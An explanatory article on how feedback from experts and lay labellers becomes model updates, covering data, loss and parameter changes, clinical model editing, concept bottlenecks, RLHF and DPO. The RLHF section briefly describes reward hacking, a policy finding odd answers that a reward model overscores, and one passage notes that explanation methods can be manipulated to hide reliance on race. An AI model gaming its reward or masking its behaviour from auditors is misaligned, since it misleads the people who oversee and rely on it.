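# How feedback from nontechnical people is turned into updates to AI models

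## From a remark to a model update

Engineers who build AI models depend on other people to tell them where the models go wrong, and most of those people have no training in machine learning. Some are domain experts, such as doctors and lawyers, who know the subject a model deals with. Others are lay users, who only use the product. A feedback channel is a route through which something these people say or do can lead to a model update, a lasting change to the model itself. Training procedures work on numbers, so every channel has to translate people's words, clicks and corrections into numbers.

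A public official reviewing a model that predicts which project proposals will win funding might remark that a proposal from a place with more people should have a better chance. A training algorithm can't use this remark directly. The official hasn't supplied a proposal with its correct score, or said how much better the chance should be or how many correct predictions to give up for it. Someone has to decide these things and express the result as numbers. The example comes from *Perspectives on incorporating expert feedback into model updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023), a review of how practitioners, the engineers and researchers who train and maintain models, can turn such feedback into model updates.

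### What training does

A model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A simple funding model might multiply a town's population by one parameter and the project's cost by another, add the results, and convert the sum to a score between 0 and 1. Large language models have billions of parameters.

Training sets those numbers by means of examples, the training data. In supervised learning, each example pairs an input with the output that the model should have given: a past proposal, say, and whether it won funding. A loss is a formula that measures how far the model's output falls from the right one. With a squared-error loss, a score of 0.8 for a proposal that did win funding (a correct output of 1) costs 0.04, and a score of 0.3 costs 0.49. The training algorithm works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes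 the changes, and repeats the process many times. Yang, in *Human in the Loop*, a set of Stanford lecture slides that apply Chen and colleagues' scheme to language technology, gives the whole objective in one line:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} L(x, y; \theta)$$

Here $D$ is the dataset of inputs $x$ and correct outputs $y$, $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ are the parameters, and $\Theta$ is the parameter space, the set of all parameter settings the practitioner allows. The goal of training is to find the setting in $\Theta$ with the smallest total loss. For a language model, $x$ is a stretch of text and $y$ is the word or word fragment that follows it, and the loss is high when the model assigns $y$ a low probability.

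Fine-tuning continues training a model from its existing parameters, usually on a much smaller dataset chosen for a particular purpose. For example, a developer might fine-tune a general language model on medical questions and doctors' answers to them.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces a response, the response receives a number called a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rewarded responses more probable. This does not require a correct output for each input. Researchers call a language model trained this way a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The reward may come from a program that checks a calculation, or from a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict how a person would judge the response.

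### Three places to put the same remark

Chen and colleagues show that a practitioner could use the official's remark to change any of three parts of the supervised objective.

The practitioner can change the data by adding examples in which the more populous place gets funding or removing past decisions in which the less populous place got it. The formula stays the same, and the retrained model learns the pattern to the extent that the new examples outweigh the old ones.

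A change to the loss adds a penalty, which practitioners call a regulariser, for breaking the official's rule. Write $f(x;\theta)$ for the model's score and $x^{+}$ for the same proposal with a larger population. One suitable penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_{x \in D} \max\bigl(0,\; f(x;\theta) - f(x^{+};\theta)\bigr).$$

If a proposal's score falls from 0.60 to 0.52 when the population rises, that proposal adds 0.08 to the sum; if the score rises, it adds nothing. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much weight the rule gets relative to accuracy on past decisions. The official never mentioned a value for $\lambda$, so the practitioner has to pick one.

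Restricting the parameter space is the strictest option. In the simple model above, the rule holds whenever the parameter that multiplies population is positive, so the practitioner can allow only positive values. The rule then holds for every proposal, whereas extra data and penalties only make violations rarer. In a large neural network, no single parameter corresponds to population, so such a restriction is much harder to write.

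Sometimes a single change to the model isn't enough to address the feedback. *FeedbackLogs* (Barker, Kallina and colleagues, 2023), which proposes a way to record what practitioners do with feedback, includes an example with an invented scenario but real measurements. A compliance team objects that an image-recognition model correctly identifies only 34% of a set of deliberately difficult vehicle pictures, when a regulator requires more than 50%. The possible remedies were a larger network (parameter space), softened training labels (loss) and altered training images (data). None reached the threshold alone, but the larger network and the altered images together raised accuracy to 55%.

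### Remarks about cases and remarks about rules

How a remark can be used to update a model also depends on its form. Observation-level feedback is about particular examples, as when a radiologist draws a box around the fracture in one X-ray. Domain-level feedback is a general statement about how the model should behave, such as the same radiologist's description of which region matters in every scan. Neither requires any knowledge of the model. Chen and colleagues combine these two levels with the three kinds of update to get six categories. The table below gives examples of each, adapted from their review.

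| | Change to the data | Change to the loss | Change to the parameter space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-level feedback | The expert wants the same prediction however an image is turned; the practitioner adds rotated copies | The expert wants two groups to receive favourable decisions at similar rates; the practitioner penalises the difference | The expert wants a model that people can follow; the practitioner allows only simple ones |
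| Observation-level feedback | The expert labels further cases; the practitioner adds them and retrains | The expert marks some mistakes as more costly than others; the practitioner weights those errors more heavily | The expert supplies a missing feature of each case; the practitioner gives the model a parameter for it |

The levels differ in how much data they affect and in how they fail. A rule such as "everyone under 18 should get a negative label" lets a practitioner label a large body of unlabelled data at once, but if the rule is badly considered, its error spreads just as widely. Yang makes this point about general feedback, and adds that the practitioner has to infer the goal behind feedback on single cases and may infer it wrongly. For example, a radiologist who corrects ten scans from one hospital may object to how the model reads fractures or to how it handles that hospital's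 scanner, and the corrections alone will not always show which.

### A lawyer comments on a recidivism model

Recidivism models predict how likely a defendant is to offend again. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) describes one such tool, COMPAS, which scores defendants on a ten-point scale to help judges across the United States make bail decisions. The news organisation ProPublica gathered data on 7,214 defendants arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and researchers have trained many models of their own on those records. A lawyer reviewing a recidivism model could make three remarks that belong in different cells of the table and call for quite different work.

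Suppose the lawyer says the records contain too few women for the model to make accurate predictions about them. This is domain-level feedback about the data. The practitioner can collect more records of women or give the existing ones more weight, but neither step changes what the records measure. In ProPublica's data, recidivism means a new arrest within two years, so if the police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, a balanced dataset will still reflect that difference.

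Or the lawyer may say that the model should not rely on race. The practitioner could delete the race column, but other columns may carry much of the same information. The practitioner could also use an explanation method, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a prediction, and change the training objective to penalise the model when race's estimated contribution is large. However, *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) notes that many standard explanation methods can be manipulated so that the reported importance of a protected attribute falls while the model's output hardly changes. The practitioner could then show the lawyer a chart in which race appears not to matter, even though the model treats defendants much as it did before. The practitioner therefore needs to check the model's decisions for each racial group.

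A lawyer may also find it easier to say that two particular defendants deserve the same treatment than to define fairness. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for turning such judgements into constraints on a model. A person looks at two people's records and chooses one of four answers: treat them the same, treat the first at least as well, treat the second at least as well, or no constraint. An algorithm then looks for the most accurate model that satisfies the constraints. Satisfying every constraint exactly may be impossible, so the practitioner sets a tolerance, $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a model that gives one defendant an 80% chance of a favourable prediction and the other 50% breaks a "treat them the same" constraint, because the gap is 0.3.

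Jung and colleagues tried this on the COMPAS data with 43 undergraduates. Each judged 50 random pairs, seeing age, race, criminal history and similar details but not whether either person had reoffended. The researchers then trained models on each student's constraints separately. Some students' views of fairness barely reduced accuracy, while others reduced it a great deal. The error rate was 0.32 without constraints and rose to 0.5 at worst. The number of constraints explained part of this variation. But even among students who had each constrained about 16 pairs, error rates differed by nearly eight percentage points at a tolerance of 0.3, and a small share of the constraints caused most of the difficulty. The researchers stress that the students had no stake in the tool, and the results are for the same records used to train the models. The study shows that a practitioner can turn judgements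 about pairs into a working constraint without asking anyone to define fairness.

The tolerance remains a weak point, because "the same treatment" doesn't specify how large a gap in scores is acceptable. Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, treats this as a second thing to ask people about, in addition to which pairs deserve protection. In his example, two people score 0 and 0.4. If the acceptable gap is 0.1, the smallest repair changes their scores to 0.15 and 0.25. If it is 0.4, no change is needed.

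### What the taxonomy leaves out

Chen and colleagues cover supervised learning and leave out reinforcement learning. That scope was reasonable for risk scores and image classifiers, but it excludes an important way in which chatbots learn from people. In reinforcement learning, feedback can enter through the reward, which is not one of the three parts of the supervised objective. Yang's slides show reinforcement learning from human feedback on a separate page, outside the taxonomy's six cells.

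They also assume that a practitioner works out by hand what to do with each piece of feedback. The practitioner has a good deal of discretion, starting with whether to read a comment as a rule or as a remark about one case. Some comments don't lead to an update. An expert who cares only about accuracy on cases like those in the training data may have nothing to add to what the model has already learned. An expert may also conclude that no model belongs in the setting at all. Chen and colleagues say practitioners must take this response seriously, but their own work does not pursue it.

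Many of the techniques that Chen and colleagues sort into the six cells come from papers that involved no domain expert. The review claims only that the techniques could be used to incorporate an expert's feedback. A later survey of machine-learning research, *What Makes An Expert?* (2024), found that when researchers draw on experts, they tend to want discrete, textbook-like information, for instance through data annotation. This is observation-level feedback, which gives the expert little room to say that the task itself is set up wrongly.

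Yang suggests that non-experts prefer commenting in ordinary language to labelling data, and labelling data to adjusting a model, but that changing the objective affects a model more than adding a modest number of labels. This describes the difficulty well, because the feedback people give most readily is the hardest to use, though Yang's view is a teacher's judgement rather than an experimental finding.

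For language models, software now does much of the work of turning feedback into updates. A chat product can store every click, or every choice between two answers, in a fixed format, and a training procedure turns thousands of these records into examples or rewards without an engineer reading each one. Another language model can convert a written complaint into a score or a corrected answer. Practitioners use their judgment earlier, when they design the form that people fill in and the procedure that processes it. If a lawyer's objection does not fit the form, it may never reach anyone who could act on it.

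### Updates, prompts and stored notes

A person can also change what a language model does without changing the model. A user who types "use shorter sentences" will probably get shorter sentences, but the model's parameters stay the same. The instruction is part of the prompt, the text that the model receives as input, and it doesn't affect anyone else's conversation. Companies also put standing instructions at the start of every conversation. These reach all users and may stay in place for months, but deleting them brings the old behaviour back. Memory features save notes, such as "this user is a nurse", and insert them into later prompts. None of this is a model update in the sense used here unless the company later adds the instruction, or the conversations it shaped, to the training data.

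Barker and colleagues, who include several of the taxonomy's creators, acknowledge that prompts do not fit their categories of data, loss and parameters, but still recommend recording changes to prompts. They also list changes that leave the model as it is but alter the interface, the documentation, the conditions under which people may use the system, and who is responsible for its failures.

In one of their cases, a team chose between the two kinds of change. A national healthcare body was developing a WhatsApp chatbot for people with asthma, and asked a clinician to act out a consultation to find out what the chatbot should cover. This produced a list of questions that come up in clinic. The team considered fine-tuning the model on a dataset built from the list, but recorded unstable training results, so it instead added the questions to the requirements it used to judge the chatbot. The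 team then asked what a clinician would cover if time allowed, and received a list of basic information that patients seldom get in a short appointment. This time it added the material to the training data, and recorded that the model reliably gave complete answers. The log contains no figures for either outcome, so readers cannot tell from it why training worked for one list and failed for the other.

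## Doctors correcting a risk-prediction model

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large project tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients to hospitalize. A model would estimate each patient's probability of dying, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. (AUC is the probability that a model scores a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so guessing gives 0.5.) The researchers decided not to use the networks on patients because a less accurate program, which produced readable rules, had learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

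The researchers raised the rule with the doctors at their next meeting, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The doctors regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, but thought the pattern in the data was probably real. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A hospital that used the model to decide on admissions might send asthmatics home, where their risk would be much higher.

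The doctors were therefore objecting to a use of the model, not to its accuracy. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) describes the unrepaired model as good for health insurers but says it needs repair before it guides treatment. The repair is hard to test because the test patients had the same intensive care as the training patients, so a model that treats asthma as dangerous can look worse on the test even if it is safer to use.

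The researchers could have fixed how the neural network handled asthma, but they worried more about similar patterns that nobody had noticed because nobody could interpret the network. For instance, it might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, if pregnant women also got especially prompt treatment. The project used logistic regression instead, which lets a practitioner find and change the weight the model gives asthma.

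### A model made of curves

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem two decades later with a generalised additive model, or GAM. It gives each feature of the patient its own curve, reads a risk score off each curve, and adds the scores:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_k(x_k)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of death, $x_1$ might be age and $x_2$ asthma, each $f$ is the curve for one feature, and $\beta_0$ is the score every patient starts from. The left-hand side is the log-odds, a scale on which 0 means a 50% chance of death and −2.2 means about 10%. The curve for age is flat at −0.27 up to 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. A doctor can read this curve as a graph, where a higher value means a higher risk of death, and compare it with what she knows about old people and pneumonia. For a yes-or-no feature such as asthma, the curve is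 two values.

The GAM reached an AUC of 0.854 on records of 14,199 patients with 46 features each. This was slightly above logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), which combine many decision trees and are hard to interpret. Asthma again seemed to lower the risk of death, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that the last two patterns had the same cause as the asthma pattern.

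To see what a correction does, suppose the asthma curve gives asthmatics a score of −0.5. (All numbers in this example are invented.) A patient whose other features add up to the average has a total of −2.2 and a predicted risk of 10%. If she has asthma, her total falls to −2.7 and her predicted risk to 6.3%. The doctor says that lowering the score for asthma is dangerous, and the practitioner has three ways to respond.

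### Editing the curve

The most direct correction is to redraw the asthma curve. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for this called GAM Changer, which shows each of the model's curves in a web browser. The user selects part of a curve and drags, flattens or smooths it, or forces it to keep rising. The edit changes the model's parameters at once, without retraining. The team, which included physicians, loaded the pneumonia model and removed the effect of asthma. In the worked example, this returns the patient's risk to 10%.

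A doctor might reasonably say that 10% is still too low. Setting the score to +0.5 would give 15.4%, but the records can't show whether that is right, because they contain few asthmatics who went without intensive care. The doctor knows the risk should be higher but has to guess by how much. Wang and colleagues call their edit conservative for this reason. The edit also leaves the other curves unchanged, so an asthmatic who has chronic lung disease still gets whatever reduction the curve for that disease gives.

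Editing the team's second model, which predicts whether a child needs treatment for sepsis, took considerable medical judgement. Predicted risk dipped slightly for temperatures between 103 and 104°F. The physician suspected this was because doctors had been waiting to see whether medicine would bring the fever down, and flattened the dip so that no child would miss treatment because of it. For fast breathing, the physician chose a gentler edit over a straight line, which would have erased a plateau that matches children with asthma and other lung conditions unrelated to sepsis. For very low blood pressure, the physician raised the risk even though many of those readings were probably errors, preferring a false alarm to a missed case.

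Edits can have side effects. The pneumonia model gave patients over 100 about the same risk as people 30 years younger, and the team raised the older patients' scores to match those of slightly younger patients. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004, but the edit affected just 28 patients in the sample, and the model now wrongly predicted death for two who had survived. The affected patients were disproportionately women, who live longer. GAM Changer displays such figures during editing and keeps a reversible history of every change, but it doesn't assess whether an edit is wise. When Wang and colleagues gave seven data scientists a loan model, five thought one odd-looking part of a curve made sense, and two of those five changed it anyway. One participant worried that anyone could add whatever relationship they wanted.

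Expert knowledge can also lower accuracy in less visible ways. In the 1990s project, medical experts had divided continuous measurements into clinically meaningful ranges, such as ages 64 to 68. When Caruana and colleagues trained their later model on those ranges instead of the raw numbers, its AUC fell by about 0.01. None of these figures measures what happens to patients. Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor it there, but their paper includes no results from its use.

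### Penalising reliance on asthma

The practitioner can instead retrain the model with a penalty for relying on asthma, weighted by a multiplier $\lambda$ as in the funding example. Let $a$ be the asthma score, and suppose the original loss rises as $(a + 0.5)^2$ when $a$ moves away from its best fit of −0.5. With a penalty of $\lambda a^2$, the total is smallest at

$$a = \frac{-0.5}{1+\lambda}.$$

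If $\lambda = 1$, the score shrinks to −0.25 and the patient's predicted risk is 7.9%. If $\lambda = 9$, the score is −0.05 and the risk is 9.5%. The penalty pulls the score towards zero but never past it, so it can implement the feedback "ignore asthma" but not "asthma is dangerous". To implement the second, the practitioner would need a penalty that applies whenever asthma lowers the predicted risk, or one that rewards a positive score.

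Retraining can also change the other curves. The asthmatic survivors are still in the data, and wheezing is one of the 46 features. If the wheezing curve drops by 0.3 to make up for the lost asthma effect, an asthmatic who wheezes has a predicted risk of 7.2% even with $\lambda = 9$. A doctor shown only the asthma curve would think the problem was gone. The lawyer had the same problem with race in the recidivism model, and the remedy is again to check the predictions for the group as a whole, in this case asthmatics.

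A penalty has the advantage of working on models without curves, such as neural networks. A practitioner can run each patient's data through the network twice, once with asthma marked "yes" and once with "no", and penalise the difference between the two predictions. However, Chen and colleagues note that experts may find it hard to express a concern mathematically.

### Changing the records

The third way is to change the training data. Caruana and colleagues list three ways the 1990s team could have repaired the data for its neural networks. Suppose the records include 200 asthmatics, of whom 12 (6%) died.

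Removing all 200 asthmatics' records takes away the misleading pattern along with everything else the records show about asthmatics. Deleting the asthma column keeps those patients in the data, but the model may then associate wheezing with the good outcomes of the 188 who survived. The last repair is to relabel every asthmatic as having died, to reflect the intensive care they needed. This reverses the pattern, but it raises the death rate among asthmatics in the data from 6% to 100%, so the model learns to predict near-certain death for them. According to Caruana and colleagues, the relabelling confuses receiving intensive care with dying.

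A more controlled way to relabel is to use a labelling function, a short program that applies an expert's rule to each record and either returns a label or abstains. Snorkel, a system developed at Stanford, combines the labels from many such functions into a probability, after estimating each function's reliability from how often it agrees with the others. Labelling functions are usually used to label new data, as with the rule about people under 18, and Chen and colleagues note that the labels are lower in quality than an expert's own.

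For pneumonia, a doctor's rule might be that asthmatics who went to intensive care would have had a 20% risk of death if they had stayed at home. The function labels those patients 0.2 instead of "survived", and the retrained model's predictions for them move towards 20%. But the doctor has again supplied a number that no hospital measured. If the practitioner tests the model against the new labels, a good result shows only that the model reproduces the doctor's estimate.

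### Correcting a concept

All of this depends on asthma being a column in the data. If the input is a knee X-ray, the model receives only the brightness of each point, and a radiologist's remark that "that isn't a bone spur" has no feature to attach to. A concept bottleneck model creates one. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the network in two. The first part, $g$, turns the image $x$ into scores for concepts that people have named in advance, and the second, $f$, predicts the outcome from those scores alone:

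$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

Koh and colleagues built a model that scores ten concepts radiologists assess, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and uses those scores to grade the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3. Someone has to mark the concepts on the training images. The model was about as accurate as an ordinary network. A radiologist who sees a wrong concept score can replace it and get a new grade. Correcting two concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. The researchers simulated these corrections by copying in the values already on file, so no radiologist took part in the test.

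Such a correction changes one prediction but not the parameters of $g$ and $f$, so the model will make the same mistake on the next similar X-ray. To update the model, a practitioner has to save the corrected concepts, add them to the training data and retrain.

Even a true correction can make a prediction worse. When Koh and colleagues trained a version that put much more weight on the final grade than on the concepts, its "bone spur" score no longer closely matched bone spurs, and replacing the scores with the correct values slightly raised the error. False corrections can also lower accuracy. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), corrections based on the true labels raised accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, from 81.74% to 87.06%, fixing 41% of the wrong predictions and altering 2.67% of the right ones. When the researchers shuffled the corrections so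 that they no longer matched the concepts, accuracy fell to 81.08%, slightly below the level without corrections.

Real people are less consistent than these simulations. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested 705 lay participants on spotting fraudulent emails and telling two species of sparrow apart. Some participants could correct the model's concepts before giving their own answer. With sparrows, they were right 88% of the time when they had made a correction and 79% when they hadn't. With emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. The researchers attribute the difference between the tasks partly to the concepts, since it is easier to agree on whether a bird has a striped chest than on whether an email contains "time pressure". Participants chose when to make corrections, so the sparrow result may partly reflect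 which birds they found easy. About a third never corrected anything, and participants sometimes changed concepts that had been right.

There is less evidence from medical experts. The study in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) included people with expertise in dermatology. Only about half of the experts' interventions corrected errors, while the rest adjusted features, and the experts said they gave the model's predictions little weight. Bogani and colleagues point out that the expert study had no group working without the model, so it can't show whether correcting concepts helped.

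### Turning advice into examples

*LIMEADE* (Lee, Downey and colleagues, 2020) updates a model that people can't interpret directly. It starts from an explanation, a simple approximation of the model that lists the features behind a particular prediction. Suppose a classifier mistakes a skier for a skateboarder. In the explanation, the user marks the patch of the image containing the skis as evidence against "skateboard". LIMEADE searches a pool of unlabelled images for similar patches, adds those images to the training data as examples of "not a skateboard", and retrains the classifier.

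The method can also give more weight to examples that resemble the original case, because advice may apply only to similar cases. For example, a computer scientist who asks for more papers about "BERT" means a language model, but a biologist may mean a gene.

LIMEADE would have the problem with relabelling if it were applied to pneumonia. The user can mark a feature as evidence for or against an outcome, but cannot tell the system to ignore it. If a doctor marked asthma as evidence of death, the system would add asthmatic patients to the data and label them "died", even if they had survived.

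Lee and colleagues compared their method with simply labelling more images. They trained 20 classifiers on two images each, then either added two more labelled images or gave advice on the original two, simulated from outlines of the objects. Advice raised accuracy by 9.33 percentage points on average, and extra labels raised it by 8.21. Extra labels did better for four of the 20 objects, and the difference was statistically significant for scissors. When the classifiers started with ten examples, advice brought no significant improvement. They add that researchers had often tested earlier advice methods on data with an artificial flaw that one piece of advice could fix.

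In another test of LIMEADE, 21 people used a website that recommends research papers, with and without the advice buttons. All 21 felt more in control with the buttons, and 17 trusted that version more. They then rated recommendations from both versions without knowing which was which. The version without advice scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

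## Labellers ranking a chatbot's answers

The doctors' corrections all concerned a named item, such as the asthma column or the bone spur score. A chatbot's answer has few named parts to correct. There are many good ways to write a polite email, and nobody has a list of features for marking what is wrong with a bad one. But most people can read two emails and say which they would rather send.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used choices of this kind to train InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows written instructions. GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet, which is different from doing what a user wants. When the researchers asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments, while InstructGPT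 wrote the story.

### The labellers and their instructions

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, known as labellers, through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It chose them partly for how well they spotted sensitive content and how often their rankings matched the researchers' own. Of the 19 who answered a survey about themselves, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, about three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. OpenAI generally told the labellers to skip tasks that needed expertise they lacked.

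Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the labellers had to guess what the customers wanted. Their instructions said that answers should be helpful, truthful and harmless. The labellers put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but in the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, the qualities Ouyang and colleagues say they really cared about. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room, so the data reflects their preferences as well as the labellers'.

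These labellers agreed with one another on which answer was better about 73% of the time. A second group, who supplied no training data, agreed 77% of the time. The researchers considered these rates quite high for such a complex task. To save money, they usually had only one person label each comparison, so the training data rarely shows where a second person would have disagreed.

### From a ranking to a reward

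The labellers first wrote sample answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 examples. The fine-tuned model then produced most of the answers for the next stage, in which labellers ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers, from A (best) to D (worst), contains six preference pairs, such as A over B and C over D, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The researchers dropped tied pairs.

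Next they trained a reward model on the pairs. This was another language model, altered so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, $r$. To connect that number to a person's choice, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that a labeller prefers A to B:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

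The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any difference between two rewards into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. For each pair of answers, the loss is $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ is the reward of the answer the labeller chose and $r_l$ is the reward of the other.

Suppose a customer asks what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin. Answer A is that the pumpkin will burst, and answer B is that nobody can predict it. The reward model first gives A a reward of 0.2 and B a reward of 0.5 (all rewards in this example are invented), so it predicts a 43% chance that a labeller will choose A. The labeller chooses A, and the loss is 0.85. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to raise A's reward and lower B's. If the rewards become 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B, the predicted chance rises to 60% and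 the loss falls to 0.51.

A single choice doesn't determine how large the gap between the two answers' rewards should be, because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Disagreement among labellers limits the gap. If three out of four labellers choose A, the best-fitting gap is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, which corresponds to a 75% chance that a labeller chooses A. Adding 5 to every reward changes none of the probabilities, because they depend only on the gaps.

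The researchers trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of the labellers, then tested them on the choices of the rest. The models correctly predicted 70% of the remaining labellers' choices, compared with 72% for the labellers they had been trained on, so the models had learned more than the habits of particular labellers.

### Training the chatbot on the reward

In the last stage, the policy answered about 31,000 customer prompts, and the reward model scored the answers without anyone needing to read them. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) made high-scoring answers more probable.

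This creates an opening for reward hacking. The reward model has learned from a limited range of answers, and the policy may find strange ones that it scores too highly. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the fine-tuned model. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The practitioner chooses $\beta$, like the multiplier $\lambda$ in the funding example, and OpenAI set it to 0.02. At that setting, if the policy makes each of an answer's 100 word fragments 10% more probable than the fine-tuned model does, the whole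 answer becomes nearly 14,000 times as probable and the penalty is 0.19. The change is worthwhile only if it raises the reward by more than that.

Despite the penalty, training made the model worse on some standard tests, including translation and reading comprehension. Raising $\beta$ didn't fully restore the lost performance. Mixing in GPT-3's original training text worked better, but some deficits remained.

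### The comparison with GPT-3

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples of good behaviour, labellers still preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. Labellers who had supplied no training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had.

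Ouyang and colleagues also report gains in accuracy. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common falsehoods, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. It showed no significant improvement on tests of social bias.

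The training, the preference figures, and the 21% and 41% all depend on labellers' judgements. If labellers tend to overlook some kind of error, the reward model won't learn to penalise it, and an evaluation by similar labellers won't reveal the failure.

### Training on the pairs directly

A developer can also skip the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the objective above, reward minus drift penalty. For any given reward, the policy that maximises it has a known form:

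$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The policy takes the reference model's probabilities, boosts the answers with high rewards, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ would be very expensive to calculate, because it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a pair, and the Bradley–Terry formula needs only their difference. It cancels, leaving a loss that contains nothing except the two models' probabilities:

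$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

This method is called direct preference optimisation, or DPO. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69, which corresponds to a predicted chance of 50%. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training makes the plain pumpkin answer four times as probable as before and the evasive answer half as probable. The gap is then 0.21, the predicted chance that a labeller prefers the plain answer is 55%, and the loss is 0.59. Pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order produce larger updates. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

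Rafailov and colleagues report that DPO matched or beat PPO at summarising and at answering single questions, using models of up to six billion parameters. DPO also avoids training a separate reward model. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, explains that a reliable reward model is difficult to train and a poor one can spoil the policy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that DPO is much simpler to implement and more stable. Developers often reuse public sets of pairs, whose answers came from some other model. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning on the preferred answers, so that the reference model resembles the one that produced the data.

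Both methods work the same way whether a person or a language model chose the better answer. Rafailov and colleagues mention related work in which a language model makes the choice, using criteria written by people. The pairs from such an LLM judge have the same format as human ones, so a developer can mix the two. The developer doesn't need anyone's opinion when a program can supply the reward, as with a sum or some kinds of code. Human comparisons remain useful for questions that no program can settle, such as whether an email is polite, and for checking whether the LLM judge's choices match people's.

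### What a choice leaves out

The labeller who prefers the plain pumpkin answer might like it because it is correct, short or confident. The pair is the same in each case, so the reward model has to learn the reason from other pairs. The real InstructGPT gave the evasive answer, listing factors such as the cannonball's size and density and the pumpkin's material that supposedly made the outcome unpredictable. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had asked labellers to reward answers that admit uncertainty. The reward model may have learned to give hedged answers higher scores even where the answer is obvious.

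A choice also doesn't show how much the difference matters. Bradley–Terry estimates the gap between two answers' scores from how consistently people choose one over the other, not from how strongly they prefer it. Suppose 95 of 100 labellers reject an answer because of a spelling mistake, but only 60 of 100 reject one with a dangerous drug dose because the other 40 don't notice it. The best-fitting gaps are 2.9 for the spelling mistake and 0.4 for the dose. Besides ranking answers, OpenAI's labellers scored each one from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for problems such as invented facts and harmful advice, but the reward model's loss used only which answer ranked higher.

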